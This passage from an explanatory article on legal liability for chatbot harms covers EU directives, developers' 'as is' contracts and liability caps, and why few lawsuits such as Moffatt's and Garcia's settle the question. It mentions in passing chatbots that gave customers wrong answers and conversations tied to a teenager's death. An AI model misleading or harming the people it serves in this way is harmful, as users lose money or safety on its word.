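The policyholder with the burst pipe can't claim under the Directive for the chatbot's answer. The pipe damaged her house, but the chatbot only cost her an insurance payment, and the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. If the answer had persuaded her to leave the water on during a freeze, she could at least argue that it helped to damage the house. As things stand, she has to rely on national contract or negligence law, much as Moffatt relied on negligent misrepresentation.

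A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped people in her position. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease claims based on fault, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. Courts could have presumed a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. But the directive's disclosure rules would not have applied to the insurer's chatbot, because they covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, courts could have presumed the link only where it was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

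### Where the contracts leave the loss

If the insurer pays the policyholder, it will probably try to recover the money from the software company, which may then try to recover it from the developer. Developers' standard contracts make that last step difficult. They typically supply the service "as is", don't promise accurate answers and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. They often cap the developer's total liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many do promise to defend business customers against copyright claims.

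Suppose the software company pays its developer €30,000 a year, and a fault in the model leads to €900,000 in losses at 50 insurers. With such a cap, the developer would owe at most €30,000, even though only the developer can correct the weights. The software company would bear the other €870,000 or, if its own contracts contain similar caps, the insurers would bear most of it.

There is a commercial case for capping a developer's liability. A developer that charges a fraction of a cent for an answer can't insure every decision that someone might base on it, and without a cap it would have to charge more or refuse risky customers. The software company also knows much better than the developer what its product is for. A higher cap for faults that the developer knew about and didn't report would deal with the worst cases without making the developer insure everything.

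These contracts bind only the companies that signed them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can't use contract terms to limit its liability to an injured person. The caps therefore wouldn't reduce the claim of the woman who got the electric shock, but they would affect which company ends up paying it.

### Why so few cases give an answer

Of these disputes, only Moffatt's ended with a decision that a company was responsible for harm to a customer, and the amount at stake was a few hundred dollars. Pieces and Workado settled. Garcia's case produced an important early ruling and then a confidential agreement. Settling may have been the best choice for each side, because it spares a family years of hearings and lets a company avoid a precedent. But a payment doesn't prove fault, and outsiders don't learn what the evidence would have shown.

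The disputes that reach a court are also unusual. Lawyers are more likely to take a case about a teenager's death than one about a €300 mistake, and most people with small losses won't spend months on a claim as Moffatt did. Someone who never discovers that an answer was wrong can't sue. Successful claims tend to need records. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the Raines found their son's conversations on his phone.

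The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots cause harm. According to the petition in the California cases, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Thirty-three lawsuits from that many people could mean that serious harm is rare, or that few families see the chats. The complaints don't show which is true, because each side chooses the passages that help it and the judge hasn't tested them at trial.

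The cases also give little guidance on the question the insurer most needs answered, which is how to divide responsibility along a supply chain. Rivers didn't consider a supplier, and ChatGPT's users deal directly with its developer. The claim against Google as a supplier of components came closest, but the parties settled before anyone decided Google's share.
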